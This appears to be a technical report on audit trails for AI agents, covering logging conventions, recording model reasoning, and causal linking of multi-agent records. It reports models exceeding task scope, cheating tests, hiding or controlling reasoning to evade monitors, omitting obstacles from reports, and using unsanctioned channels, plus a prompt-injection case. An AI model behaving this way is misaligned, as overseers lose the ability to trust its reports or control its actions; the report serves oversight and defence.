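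Where the logging software is installed affects which fields a designer can fill. Code inside the harness has access to the prompt and any stated plan, while a program outside it can observe effects that the harness may not report. One such outside program, AgentSight, monitors an agent's exchanges with the model and its effects on the operating system without changes to the agent's code, but it has to work out which agent activity caused which effect. Few of the 16 methods combine information from inside and outside the harness.

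All 16 come from research, and Wang and colleagues left out industrial documentation that lacked technical and empirical detail. Commercial products may do better on permissions, because companies often already have access control systems.

### What OpenTelemetry records by default

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for the traces and other measurements that programs report. Several of the open-source agent loggers that Wang and colleagues list build on it. Its conventions for generative AI name fields and classify each one as required, required under certain conditions, recommended, or "opt-in", which means that software leaves the field out unless the user switches it on.

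In April 2026, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* required only two fields in every span that records a program invoking an agent: the type of operation and the provider of the model. If the operation failed, the span also had to give the type of error. The conventions required the agent's name, version and identifier, and an identifier for the conversation, where these were available. The recommended fields included token counts, the model's settings and the name of the model that responded, which can be more specific than the name in the request.

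The contents, including the system prompt, the messages to and from the model, and the definitions of the available tools, were all opt-in. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* treated tool calls the same way, recommending the tool's name and an identifier for the call but making the arguments and results opt-in. It gives sensible reasons: the contents are often large and sensitive, storing them can be expensive or raise regulatory problems, and a company may want to give different people access to operational data and to users' data.

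Developers can leave the contents out, which is the default, record them in the spans, or store them elsewhere and put a reference in the span. OpenTelemetry considers the second option suitable for testing, for example, and recommends the third for production systems where the data is large or sensitive. The third suits an audit trail well because the operator can control access to the contents separately. But the convention for writing those references was still only a "to do" note on the page, so two companies could both follow the recommendation and be unable to read the references in each other's logs.

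With the default settings, a trace of the email case would probably contain the agent's name, the model, the token counts, and a successful call to a tool such as "send_email". It would not contain the email's recipient or text, or the customer records the agent had read. The block on the first attempt would appear only if the software reported it as an error. Such a trace is good for measuring cost and speed but much less useful to an auditor.

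Even with every optional field switched on, the log would not include the approval, because neither the agent fields nor the tool fields have a place to record a human decision or the permissions in force. TinyFish, a software vendor, also says that approvals are missing, and adds that the conventions have no way to link an approval to the action it authorised. Companies can add their own fields, but each may name them differently, so an outside auditor would have to learn new field names for every log.

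Sampling creates another gap, because operators of busy systems often keep only some of their traces. The conventions mark certain fields as useful for deciding which ones to keep. A sample is enough to measure average speed, but an auditor may need a run that the software discarded. An operator that uses OpenTelemetry's optional mechanism for uploading contents to separate storage may also hold a customer's messages with no trace to explain them, because that mechanism should run whether or not the software keeps the trace.

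The conventions are still changing. OpenTelemetry has moved them to a separate repository, and TrueFoundry, another vendor, reported in August 2026 that this repository still had the status "Development". TrueFoundry also reported that the conventions now cover memory operations, which the April list did not include. A designer who adopts the conventions should record their version with the log, so that a later reader knows what each field meant.

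### How much to record

A designer who has a list of fields still has to decide whether to fill them for every event. The three broad options are to record everything, only actions above some threshold of significance, or only authority and effect.

Ezell and colleagues recommend logging complete inputs and outputs by default, which is close to recording everything. The best argument for this is that incidents are hard to foresee and evidence that wasn't recorded can't be recovered later. Choosing what to log means predicting what will matter, and those predictions are likely to be worst for new kinds of failure. Wang and colleagues also point out that an early mistake can pass through plans, messages and several tool calls before it does harm. A complete record preserves those intermediate steps, even if they looked unimportant at the time.

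In practice, a rule to log everything captures only what passes through the components connected to the log. If an agent's permissions sit in a separate access-control system, an investigator can read thousands of pages of transcript without learning whether the agent was allowed to act. Logging everything also seriously weakens privacy, since a support agent's log would hold a copy of every customer record the agent read. Wang and colleagues argue that designers should look for the smallest set of evidence sufficient for a given purpose, and suggest finding it by withholding one type of record at a time to see whether the analysis still works.

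A threshold would limit the log to the actions most likely to matter. Agents spend much of their time searching, reading files and reformatting text, and far fewer of their actions pay money, delete data or message an outsider. A log of only those rarer actions is short enough for a person to read in full, and it exposes much less about everyone else. The designer can also state the rule in terms a program can apply, such as logging every deletion and every payment over €100. Ezell and colleagues apply a related idea to how long logs are kept, rather than to what goes into them. They suggest keeping logs for longer if an agent helps with financial decisions, can buy things through users' accounts or views material about weapons.

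Someone has to set the threshold for logging an event before the outcome is known. Ezell and colleagues describe a support agent that normally looks up a customer's order history before giving advice. When the service has received too many requests, it refuses the lookup, and the agent gives generic advice instead. A failed lookup is minor by almost any standard, so the log would omit it. If a customer later complained about bad advice, an investigator would find no cause in the log. Asking the model to rate the significance of each action doesn't solve this, because a model that misinterprets an action will probably also misjudge how much it matters.

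Under the rule of authority and effect, the log records who or what authorised each action and what changed as a result, and leaves out prompts, retrieved text and reasoning. The Consolidated Audit Trail for securities follows much the same rule. This may be the best of the three rules for questions of responsibility. A court or regulator can use such a record without understanding how the model works. Outsiders can often confirm the effects from separate records, such as a bank's record of a payment or a mail server's record of a message. The log also stays useful when the operator changes the model, and it contains relatively little text about other people.

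For EchoLeak, a log of authority and effect could show that the user had given Copilot access to the mailbox and that confidential data had left the company, but it would omit the text of the attacker's email. Without that text, the investigator could not distinguish an attack from a user deliberately asking Copilot to send the data out, and might blame the user. The rule can also miss harm inside the system. AgentLeak, one of the studies Wang and colleagues review, looked at messages between agents as well as final outputs, and found that private information can spread through the messages without appearing in the output. If "effect" means only a change in the outside world, the log will not record this.

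The log should probably always record authority and effect, with an entry for every action and every refusal, because almost any investigation will need them and existing tools are worst at recording authority. The contents can go into a separate store with stricter access, as in OpenTelemetry's third arrangement. It is safer to use a threshold to decide how long to keep the contents than whether to record them, because a harmless-looking step that caused damage will still be on record if the complaint arrives soon enough. For an agent that only reformats documents, an operator might reasonably store no contents at all, if it accepts that it may never be able to explain some of the agent's mistakes.

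## Whether to record the model's reasoning

The model's reasoning is the most disputed item that could go into a restricted store. It is often the only recorded evidence of why an agent did something, but experiments show that it can leave out what changed the model's answer.

### Four kinds of text called reasoning

A log field called "reasoning" may hold any of four things:

- the raw chain of thought, which the model generates before it answers or calls a tool;
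- a summary of that text, which the provider supplies and another model usually writes;
- a plan that the agent writes down as part of its work, such as a to-do list in a file;
- an explanation that someone asks the model for afterwards.

A model's explanation of an earlier run is the weakest evidence, because the model keeps no private memory of that run. It can only read the records it is given and produce a plausible account of them, much as an outsider would.

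Wang and colleagues count a logging method as recording reasoning if it captures plans or rationales that the agent explicitly exposes during the run. Two methods can meet this definition and still capture very different evidence, so the log needs a field for the type of reasoning text recorded.

A company can always record plans and later explanations, because they are ordinary output. It can also record the raw chain of thought if it runs an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) on its own machines. If another firm hosts the model, the company can record only what that provider returns. In 2025 OpenAI and Google gave developers summaries in place of the raw text, and Anthropic did the same for the longer reasoning of its Claude 4 models. Providers can change this with each release, so a designer has to check the documentation for the exact model. The contract should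 state whether the provider keeps the raw text and whether an investigator could get it.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites an evaluation by Algaba and colleagues of how much summaries and full traces of a model's reasoning help a reader predict whether its answer is correct. The benefit varied substantially with the reader's ability and with whether the reader could see the prompt. A company that can get only summaries should therefore at least store the prompts with them.

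### What reasoning adds to a record of actions

An agent's actions seldom show why it took them. In the EchoLeak case, the model could have made the same tool calls whether the attacker's instructions had fooled it or it had knowingly followed them, but its reasoning might have differed.

A record of the model's reasoning can change how an investigator explains its actions. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulated networks, the model sometimes attacked targets outside its task. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that the model had often recognised the limits of the task in its reasoning and then gone beyond them. With only the tool calls, an investigator could have concluded that the model had misread its instructions. The wording of the instructions also mattered, since the behaviour fell substantially when AISI told the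 model that anything not listed was out of scope.

Ezell and colleagues give another example, in which an OpenAI agent's chain of thought revealed a strategy to cheat an evaluation by skipping its unit tests. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who led an investigation of the Hugging Face attack, wrote that the work would have been much harder without such text, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026).

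There is also more systematic evidence. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, from December 2025, found that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. The paper behind that result, *Monitoring monitorability*, scores a monitor by

TPR × TNR

where TPR is the share of misbehaving runs that the monitor flags and TNR is the share of innocent runs that it correctly leaves alone. A monitor that flags everything scores zero, as does one that flags nothing. One that catches 90% of the bad runs and clears 80% of the good ones scores 0.72. A score like this requires researchers who already know which runs were bad and what kind of misbehaviour to look for. An investigator who starts from a complaint often knows neither, so the benefit in an audit may be smaller.

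The 2026 Singapore Consensus asks developers to log how an agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected, and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. This information is hard to find elsewhere, because a rejected plan produces no actions to log, and the assembled prompt shows that the model received twenty documents but not which of them affected the outcome. However, the Consensus also acknowledges research showing that reasoning traces don't always match the model's underlying reasoning, so an operator could log all of this and still have the wrong explanation for what the agent did.

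### How often reasoning omits what changed the answer

Reasoning is faithful if it reports the factors that determined what the model did. It is monitorable if a reader can use it to find out something specific, such as whether the model is about to cause harm. Each property needs its own evidence, as the title of *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) indicates. For example, an agent's reasoning might give a false account of why the agent preferred one supplier but still mention that the agent is about to skip the approval step.

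Researchers usually test faithfulness with hints. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a typical version:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. The researchers pick one of the other options at random and ask again, with an added line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B."
3. They keep only the cases in which the model switches to the suggested option.
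4. They check whether the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

The usual score is the share of switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint. In the best-known experiment of this kind, which researchers at Anthropic ran in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of switched answers and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

Some newer studies report higher rates of acknowledgement. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 open-weight reasoning models. The thinking text acknowledged the hint in about 88% of them. The 2025 figures come from different models and hints, so the higher rate doesn't establish that models have become more likely to acknowledge hints.

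Measured faithfulness also depends heavily on how it is scored. In *Lie to Me* (2026), one automated classifier judged 69.7% of the reasoning faithful and another judged 82.6%. They disagreed most about hints that appeal to a person's opinion or to the model's own earlier answer. *Lie to Me* also found that models acknowledged hints involving social pressure less often than hints involving a broken rule. This is a problem for audits because agents take instructions from people, and an agent's reasoning may not show that it deferred to one of them.

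*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* objects to the test itself, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. It adds that searching for certain words can also mislead because a model may mention a hint that had no influence on it. The first point is fair, since any short account of a decision leaves something out. But the paper's experiments used fairly small models on general-knowledge questions. And if the reasoning omits an instruction that an attacker put in a web page, it lacks the information an investigator needs, even if the rest of the account is reasonable.

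### Reasoning is becoming harder to monitor

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that leading models were surprisingly bad at controlling what appeared in their chains of thought. This seemed encouraging because it suggested that they might also be unable to disguise their reasoning from a monitor. Larger models had somewhat more control, but it fell quickly with more post-training and longer reasoning.

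The evidence changed in September with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described as less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. Financial Express reported that when OpenAI instructed the models to modify their reasoning, in chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. In some other test runs, Astra produced tool calls but no written reasoning.

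OpenAI added that its findings about evasion came largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall. The reasoning in an ordinary Astra run may therefore still be informative. But an audit deals with runs in which something went wrong, and average behavior is the poorest guide to those runs. OpenAI concluded that auditing needs techniques beyond the chain of thought.

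The decline will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) studied monitorability indirectly, through how well a model solves problems without writing out its reasoning and how well it controls what it writes. Models that are better at predicting text did better without written reasoning, as did models with certain architectures. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts, and training on model-generated text could both increase control. The researchers call both measures imperfect but expect models to become harder to monitor as they grow more capable. OpenAI's next release fits this expectation. Its documentation, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitoring in some tests.

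One cause may be that the model writes down less of its reasoning. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, OpenAI changed its architecture so that a model can compute for longer before it writes each piece of its chain of thought, and the sparser text is harder to interpret. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability. Without one, a company that switches models may not know that the reasoning field in its log has become less informative.

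### Reasoning as a lead, and the problem of graders

An investigator can still use the recorded reasoning as a lead. Suppose the reasoning in the email case reads "the user has already approved this". The investigator can look for an approval entry and compare the text the person saw with the text that was sent. If there is no such entry, the sentence proves only that the model wrote it. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) similarly call live monitoring of reasoning promising but imperfect, and recommend using it alongside other methods. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes monitors that use both a model's reasoning and its actions.

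A specific statement that other records confirm is good evidence. Silence is much weaker, and the hint experiments give a sense of how much weaker. Suppose an investigator thinks it equally likely that a suspicious document did or did not influence an agent, and the reasoning never mentions the document. If m is the rate at which the model mentions real influences, and it never mentions a document that had none, the probability of influence is now

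(1 − m) / (2 − m).

If m is 25%, as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this probability is 43%, so the silence has barely changed it. If m is roughly 88%, as in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, it is 11%. An investigator seldom knows m for the model and the kind of influence in question, so they should not clear an agent because its reasoning looks innocent.

Developers can also try to keep reasoning informative by hiding it from training graders, the programs or models that score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. If a grader scores the reasoning and penalizes mentions of a forbidden shortcut, the model can raise its score by taking the shortcut without mentioning it. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, which found that such penalties could lead models to hide the behaviour.

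A company that only uses agents can cause the same problem by accident if it fine-tunes a model on past runs and selects those whose logged reasoning looks good. It is then using its audit trail to grade the reasoning. It should keep the reasoning store out of any training data and select runs by their results instead. This is worth doing but removes only one cause of the decline, because a model may still be able to solve the problem without writing anything down.

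### A rule for the log

If an agent can take actions that someone might later contest, the operator should record the most direct form of reasoning it can get, and no finding should rest on that reasoning alone. In practice this means that:

- each entry states whether the text is raw reasoning, a summary or a plan, and which model wrote it;
- the entry links to the prompt that came before it and the action that followed;
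- if the provider returns no reasoning, the log records that fact, so that nobody later mistakes the gap for a deletion;
- any claim in an audit report that comes from reasoning also cites a record that the model did not write, such as a tool's result or a policy check.

If someone asks an agent to explain an event afterwards, the explanation belongs in the investigator's notes. It would look like evidence from the time of the event if it were put in the audit trail, and readers tend to give too much weight to an agent's own words.

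### When only a message reaches the next agent

An agent usually passes on its answer but not its reasoning, which can leave out a lot of information. In 55.4% of the cases in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, the model acknowledged the hint in its thinking text but not in its answer, while the reverse happened in 0.5%. The gap was wider for some models in *Lie to Me*, where GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93% of its thinking traces and in none of its answers. Those figures are approximate because they come from keyword matching, but a difference that large is unlikely to be an artefact of the method.

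In the recruitment example, suppose the checking agent's query to the register timed out, and the agent wrote "qualification not confirmed" in the shared file. It mentioned the timeout in its reasoning but left it out of the note. The ranking agent reads the note, reasons that an unconfirmed qualification should count against the applicant, and lowers the ranking. The ranking agent's reasoning is faithful, but an investigator who reads only its log will still get the wrong explanation. Agents may often leave such problems out of their reports to each other. According to the documentation that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work.

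The receiving agent's log should treat a message as a claim by the sender, and the sender's operator should keep the reasoning behind it. If the two agents belong to different companies, the contract can require each company to keep that reasoning for as long as the other keeps the message. Sending the full reasoning with every message would remove the need to rely on the sender's operator for it, but would also give the other company any personal data it contains. The reasoning would also become input to the receiving agent, which might act on a plan that the sender had considered and rejected.

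## Linking the records of several agents

A company can keep a good log for each of its agents and still be unable to explain what they did together, because the fields for a single agent don't show which entry in one agent's log led to which entry in another's.

Suppose three agents handle a company's payments to suppliers. A planner, P, approves version 6 of a file that holds the suppliers' account numbers. P then asks a researcher, R, to update the file and a payer, Y, to pay an invoice. R writes version 7, with a wrong account number for one supplier. Y reads version 7 and pays the wrong account. Y's clock runs three seconds slow, so the logs look like this:

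| Event | Real time | Time in the log |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P approves version 6 and sends both tasks | 10:00:00 | 10:00:00 |
| R writes version 7 | 10:00:05 | 10:00:05 |
| Y reads the file | 10:00:06 | 10:00:03 |
| Y pays | 10:00:07 | 10:00:04 |

According to the timestamps, Y made the payment one second before R changed the file. An investigator who sorts the entries by time would probably conclude that the wrong number was already in version 6, and blame P for approving it. Accurate clocks would put the events in the right order, but they wouldn't show that Y had read what R wrote.

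### What to add to each entry

To connect the three logs, the designer has to add five things to the fields that each agent already records.

| Addition | In the payment example | What is lost without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A stable identity for each agent instance | This particular run of the payer, and not "the payer" in general | Nobody can tell which of several copies acted |
| A job identifier, passed along with every call | One number shared by P, R and Y | Investigators have to guess which entries belong together |
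| The parent of each task | The step in which P created Y's task | Y's payment has no visible origin |
| The delegation chain, with the permissions at that moment | What P allowed Y to pay, and from which file | Nobody can tell whether the payment was within Y's authority |
| Versions of shared state read and written | R wrote version 7 and Y read version 7 | The wrong number seems to come from nowhere |

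Each instance needs its own identity because, as Chan and colleagues point out, instances of the same underlying system can have different tools and prompts. The harness should keep that identity when it retries a step and never reuse it for another instance. If the harness restarts Y after a crash, the log should show whether Y kept its memory.

The log needs an entry each time one agent creates another. ReDel, one of the logging systems in the survey by Wang and colleagues, records when each agent is created, how its relationships to the others change, and the messages between them. This works for agents that the harness starts, but if an agent starts a copy of itself through an outside service, the harness may log only an ordinary call to that service.

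The harness has to write all these identifiers itself, because an attacker can forge anything that arrives as text. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study in which a simple check relied on the origin stated in tool outputs. A single planted line defeated the check in most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The researchers fixed this by tying each tool result to the call that produced it.

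### Passing identifiers along with each call

Software companies already link the records of separate programs through trace context propagation, which works as follows:

1. When a job starts, the first program generates a random trace ID for the whole job and a span ID for its own operation.
2. When it calls another program, it sends both IDs with the request, usually in a header separate from the message.
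3. The receiving program gives its own operation a new span ID. It logs the trace ID and records the caller's span ID as the parent.
4. If it makes further calls, it passes on the same trace ID with its own span ID.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) has standardised a header called "traceparent" for this purpose. It contains a 16-byte trace ID, an 8-byte span ID, and a flag that indicates whether the caller may have recorded its part of the trace. A program that collects the spans can then join them into a tree without comparing clocks. Wang and colleagues describe methods based on OpenTelemetry that connect agents, models and tools in this way, including exchanges between agents.

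In the payment example, the tree has P at the top, with R and Y as branches below it. The investigator learns that both agents worked for P on the same job. But nothing connects R's write with Y's read, because the agents communicated through a file and no header travelled with it.

OpenTelemetry lets a span carry links to spans other than its parent, so Y's harness could add a link to R's write. To do this, the harness needs the ID of the span that wrote version 7, so the file store has to save the writer's IDs with each version. An agent's memory has to save these IDs with each note too. If a note from a March run affects a run in June, the two runs have different trace IDs, so an investigator can connect them only if the March ID is stored with the note.

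The method also fails if any program along the way doesn't forward the header. The next program then starts a new trace, and the job's records are split between two traces with nothing to link them.

### Lamport's happened-before relation

A trace tree shows which task came from which. To find every event that could have influenced another, an investigator needs a more general relation, which Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, defined without any reference to clocks. Event a happened before event b, written a → b, in three cases:

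- a and b belong to the same process, and a comes first;
- a is the sending of a message, and b is the receipt of that message;
- there is a third event c such that a → c and c → b.

For an audit, a → b means that a could have affected b. If neither a → b nor b → a holds, Lamport calls the events concurrent, even if they happened hours apart. A process here is anything whose events form a single sequence. An agent that takes one step at a time is one process, but an agent that makes several tool calls at once is better treated as several.

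Lamport also described a simple way to number events. Each process keeps a counter, raises it between events and sends the current value with every message. A process that receives a message moves its own counter past the value in the message. If a → b, then a always has the lower number. The reverse doesn't hold, since two unrelated events will usually have different numbers too. An investigator who sees that a has the lower number therefore still can't tell whether a could have affected b.

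### Vector clocks

A vector clock solves this by keeping one counter for every process instead of a single number. Computer scientists usually credit it to Colin Fidge and Friedemann Mattern, who seem to have worked independently in the late 1980s, according to *Who invented vector clocks?*. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) gives the update rule. If V is the vector that agent i keeps, then:

- at each event of its own, agent i sets V[i] = V[i] + 1;
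- when it sends a message, it does the same and attaches V to the message;
- when it receives a message with stamp M, it sets V[i] = V[i] + 1 and, for every other agent j, V[j] = max(V[j], M[j]).

One event precedes another if their stamps differ and no number in the first event's stamp is larger than the corresponding number in the second's. If each stamp has at least one number larger than the corresponding number in the other, the events are concurrent.

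The table below applies the rule to the payment example. The stamps are in the order (P, R, Y), and P's approval and the sending of both tasks count as one event.

| Event | If only messages are tracked | If reading the file counts as a receipt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P approves version 6 and sends both tasks | (1,0,0) | (1,0,0) |
| R receives its task | (1,1,0) | (1,1,0) |
| R writes version 7 | (1,2,0) | (1,2,0) |
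| Y receives its task | (1,0,1) | (1,0,1) |
| Y reads the file | (1,0,2) | (1,2,2) |
| Y pays | (1,0,3) | (1,2,3) |

In the middle column, R's write is stamped (1,2,0) and the payment is stamped (1,0,3). The write has the larger second number and the payment has the larger third number, so the two events look unrelated, and an investigator who trusted these stamps would conclude that R's write did not lead to the payment.

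In the right-hand column, the file store saves R's stamp, (1,2,0), with version 7. When Y reads the file, Y's harness merges that stamp into its own, and the payment's stamp becomes (1,2,3). No number in R's stamp exceeds the corresponding number in the payment's stamp, so R's write could have affected the payment, and Y's slow clock doesn't change this result.

Vector clocks can also show that an agent did not ignore information, even when the timestamps suggest it did. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) describes a team of agents that reviews software changes. One agent tests a change and another, the committer, decides whether to merge it. The committer receives a message that the change passed the required tests. A later test fails, but the committer merges the change before the message about the failure arrives. A log sorted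 by the time of sending puts the failure before the merge, so the committer seems to have ignored it. In the causal order, the failure doesn't precede the merge, because the committer could not yet have known about it.

Bollig uses this information while the agents are running. Before a merge, the committer's software checks that the latest test status it can know about is a pass, and that the result is for the version being merged, since the change may have been edited after it passed. Bollig proved that each agent can evaluate such conditions correctly from its vector clock and the data that arrives with messages. He verified the central theorem in Lean, a program for checking proofs.

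The committer can still follow its rule exactly and merge faulty code. An auditor with the vector clocks could then see that the problem was the slow delivery of a test result, and that changing the committer's instructions wouldn't fix it.

### When version numbers are enough

Many systems can use something simpler than vector clocks. Cheriton and Skeen (1993), in *Understanding the Limitations of Causally and Totally Ordered Communication*, argued against building causal order into the message system. In their example, a factory runs two copies of a control program. One copy receives a request to start processing a batch of goods, and the other receives a request to stop. Both copies update a shared database and then announce the change. The announcements can arrive in the wrong order, because the actual order was set in the database, which the message system doesn't track. Cheriton and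 Skeen's remedy is to give the batch's database record a version number, so that recipients can put the announcements in order.

The same remedy works for the supplier file. If R's entry records that it wrote version 7 and Y's entry records that it read version 7, the investigator can link the two entries without vector clocks. This link is also more precise, because a vector clock only shows that Y acted after something R had done.

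Linking records is harder when agents share several files. *Token Coherence* (2026), a paper on keeping shared material consistent among agents, concludes that version numbers are sufficient for a single item but that dependencies between items may require full vector clocks. Suppose R copies the wrong account number from the supplier file into a payment list, and Y reads only the list. The list's version number contains no information about the supplier file. The investigator can still find the connection if R's log records what R read before writing the list, but this requires one more complete log.

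The main advantage of vector clocks for an audit is that an investigator can compare two stamps without the logs in between. Even if R's log were missing, the investigator could tell from the stamp (1,2,3) on the payment that R had recorded at least two events before Y paid, and that these could have affected the payment.

The drawback is size, since each stamp needs a number for every agent. With 1,200 agents and 8 bytes per number, one stamp takes 9,600 bytes, about 18 times the average size of a whole log record in Shah and Kathrotia's system. Agents that appear during the run also need a place in every stamp. *Accurate Distributed Tracing for Large-Scale AI Infrastructure* (2026), which deals with the computer clusters that run AI models, lists some alternatives. Interval tree clocks let participants join and leave but have more complicated rules. Bloom clocks approximate the causal order,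 and occasionally show one event as preceding another when the two were unrelated. An investigator could use a Bloom clock to find leads but shouldn't blame an agent on that basis.

Most designers should probably start with parent links and version numbers. Vector clocks are worth adding when a small, fairly fixed group of agents works at the same time on several shared stores, or when some logs are likely to be missing.

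### Recording who passed on what authority

Whether an action was authorised does not depend on causal order. P approved version 6, but Y paid from version 7. If P had told Y to pay from the approved version, Y exceeded its authority. If P had told Y to use the current file, Y did as instructed, and the problem was how P gave the instruction.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends keeping two separate graphs. The delegation graph records who holds authority and who passed it to whom. The provenance graph records where content came from and where it can go. An auditor needs both to judge a tool call, because the delegation graph shows what authority was available and the provenance graph shows whether the content that prompted the call was allowed to trigger the use of that authority. For example, an email in a user's inbox can prompt an agent to make a payment,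 even though the sender has no authority over the user's money.

In a well-designed delegation graph, authority never grows as it passes from one agent to the next. One agent can split a task among several others, and one agent can work for several, so the graph isn't always a simple chain. Suppose Y takes payment tasks from P, with a limit of €1,000, and refund tasks from another agent, with a limit of €10,000. If the log lists only Y's total permissions, a €5,000 payment to a supplier looks legitimate, even though it exceeds P's limit. The log therefore has to record the permissions that came with each task.

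Shah and Kathrotia propose a record for each delegation. The record contains the task, the sources of the material passed on, the permissions given to the sub-agent, and a hash of the result the sub-agent returns. An ordinary program can then check that the sub-agent's permissions are a subset of the delegating agent's. The harness should write the record when the agent delegates the task.

Approvals also need a counter. Agents retry failed steps, revise their plans and resume after crashes, and Shah and Kathrotia cite work showing that this can cause a single approval to be executed several times, even when the system issues a fresh single-use token for each attempt. Suppose Y pays an invoice and crashes before it logs the result. After a restart it pays again, and both payments point to the same valid approval. If the harness counts the uses of each approval and keeps the count where the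 agent cannot alter it, the second payment is visible as a repeat, and the harness can refuse to make it.

### Provenance graphs

An investigator usually starts from the harm and works backwards. In the payment example, the investigator would trace the payment to Y's step, then to version 7 of the supplier file, then to R's step, and perhaps to a web page where R found the wrong number. A provenance graph stores these connections.

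Shah and Kathrotia build the graph from records of every transfer of content, for example from a web page into an agent's prompt, from the prompt into memory, or from one agent to another. Each record lists the identifiers and hashes of its inputs and outputs, so a program can join two records when the output of one is the input of the other.

The connections have to survive when the harness rewrites text. Many systems merge old memories to save space, and a merged note may keep a claim but lose its source's restrictions. If R had noted that an account number came from an unverified web page, the merged memory might contain only the number. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that found this loss in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. In that study, storing a label for the source's authority with each memory eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

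Shah and Kathrotia also tested how much the connections help an investigation. They ran a test system 240 times and planted a fault in half of the runs. With the full records, a program that worked backwards identified the exact step at fault in 98.3% of the faulty runs. Without the fields for the inputs and outputs of each transfer, it succeeded in only 48.3%. With only a log of tool calls, it succeeded in 16.7%. Shah and Kathrotia designed both the faults and the records, so the 98.3% is weak evidence about real incidents. The drop to 48.3% is more informative because it shows how much of the tracing depended on the connections.

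Delegation records take little time and storage. Writing one took a median of about 15 microseconds, and the average record was 530 bytes, not counting the full text of the messages, which the system stores elsewhere.

Researchers have also tried to work out the connections after a run has failed. DeFA, one of the methods Shah and Kathrotia describe, builds a dependency graph from an existing log and follows it back from the failure. It was the most accurate of the methods compared on Who&When, a collection of logs from failed multi-agent runs. This is useful for old logs that lack identifiers, but the graph is an inference about which events affected which. An operator who can still change the harness should record the connections directly.

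Even a complete graph is not enough to determine who is responsible. Shah and Kathrotia cite an analysis of teams of people and agents which found that no rule for assigning responsibility can meet four basic requirements at once when the team's combined autonomy passes a threshold and its members influence each other in a loop. An investigator can still use the graph to find which step introduced the wrong account number, but not to determine how much of the blame belongs to the person who let R edit the file unsupervised.

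### Possible influence and unrecorded channels

A path from one event to another shows only that the first could have influenced the second. Cheriton and Skeen use the term "false causality" for cases such as a program sending a message just after receiving one, when a timer triggered the sending.

Causal order is especially likely to leave too many possible causes in systems with an orchestrator. Suppose ten agents report to a planner, which reads all the reports before it sends out the next round of tasks. Every report in the first round then precedes every task in the second, so the causal order rules out almost none of the reports as causes of a given task.

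An investigator can narrow the possibilities by comparing contents. If the wrong account number appears in version 7 and in the payment but not in version 6, the file is almost certainly the source. This is much harder when an agent has rephrased what it read. The investigator can then rerun Y's step with version 6 instead of version 7 and see whether the result changes. This takes several runs because a model's output varies.

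The log of the assembled prompt also helps narrow down what could have influenced an agent's action. Under Lamport's first rule, everything the agent did earlier counts as a possible influence, but a language model normally responds only to the text it receives. A passage that the harness has since removed from the prompt should no longer affect the agent, unless it was kept in a summary or a memory.

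One exception involves the KV cache, the intermediate results from earlier text that the server running the model often keeps to avoid computing them again. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests on seven families of open-weight models in which the harness abandoned a line of work and removed its text from the prompt. The leftover cache still changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases. Shah and Kathrotia expect this effect mainly where a server keeps one session open over many turns. They recommend recording an identifier for the cache whenever the harness returns an agent to an earlier state.

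The opposite mistake is to miss an influence because nobody recorded the route it took. Lamport gives the example of a person who enters a request on one computer and then telephones a friend in another city, who enters a second request on a different computer. The system may put the second request first because the phone call took place outside it. An audit trail can miss R's influence on Y in the same way if an employee reads R's report and types the account number into a chat with Y.

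Lamport offers two remedies. The first person can read out their request's timestamp over the telephone, so that the friend can ask the system for a later one. Or the system can use physical clocks that agree closely enough to get the order right. The first remedy is better for an audit because it records the link as well as the order. A company could apply it by printing an identifier on every report an agent produces and asking staff to quote it when they reuse the contents.

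Programs can also affect one another through the outside world. In another of Cheriton and Skeen's examples, a program that controls a furnace sends a warning about a fire, and later a warning about a second fire. A separate monitor reports that the first fire is out, but its message arrives last, so the recipient believes that nothing is burning. The fire connected the two programs, but it carried no identifier that could link their messages. Agents are similarly connected by the websites they change, the prices they move and the computers they share. They may also communicate through channels that nobody planned, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack did when they used an unsanctioned message board. Shah and Kathrotia list such side channels among the problems their design does not solve.

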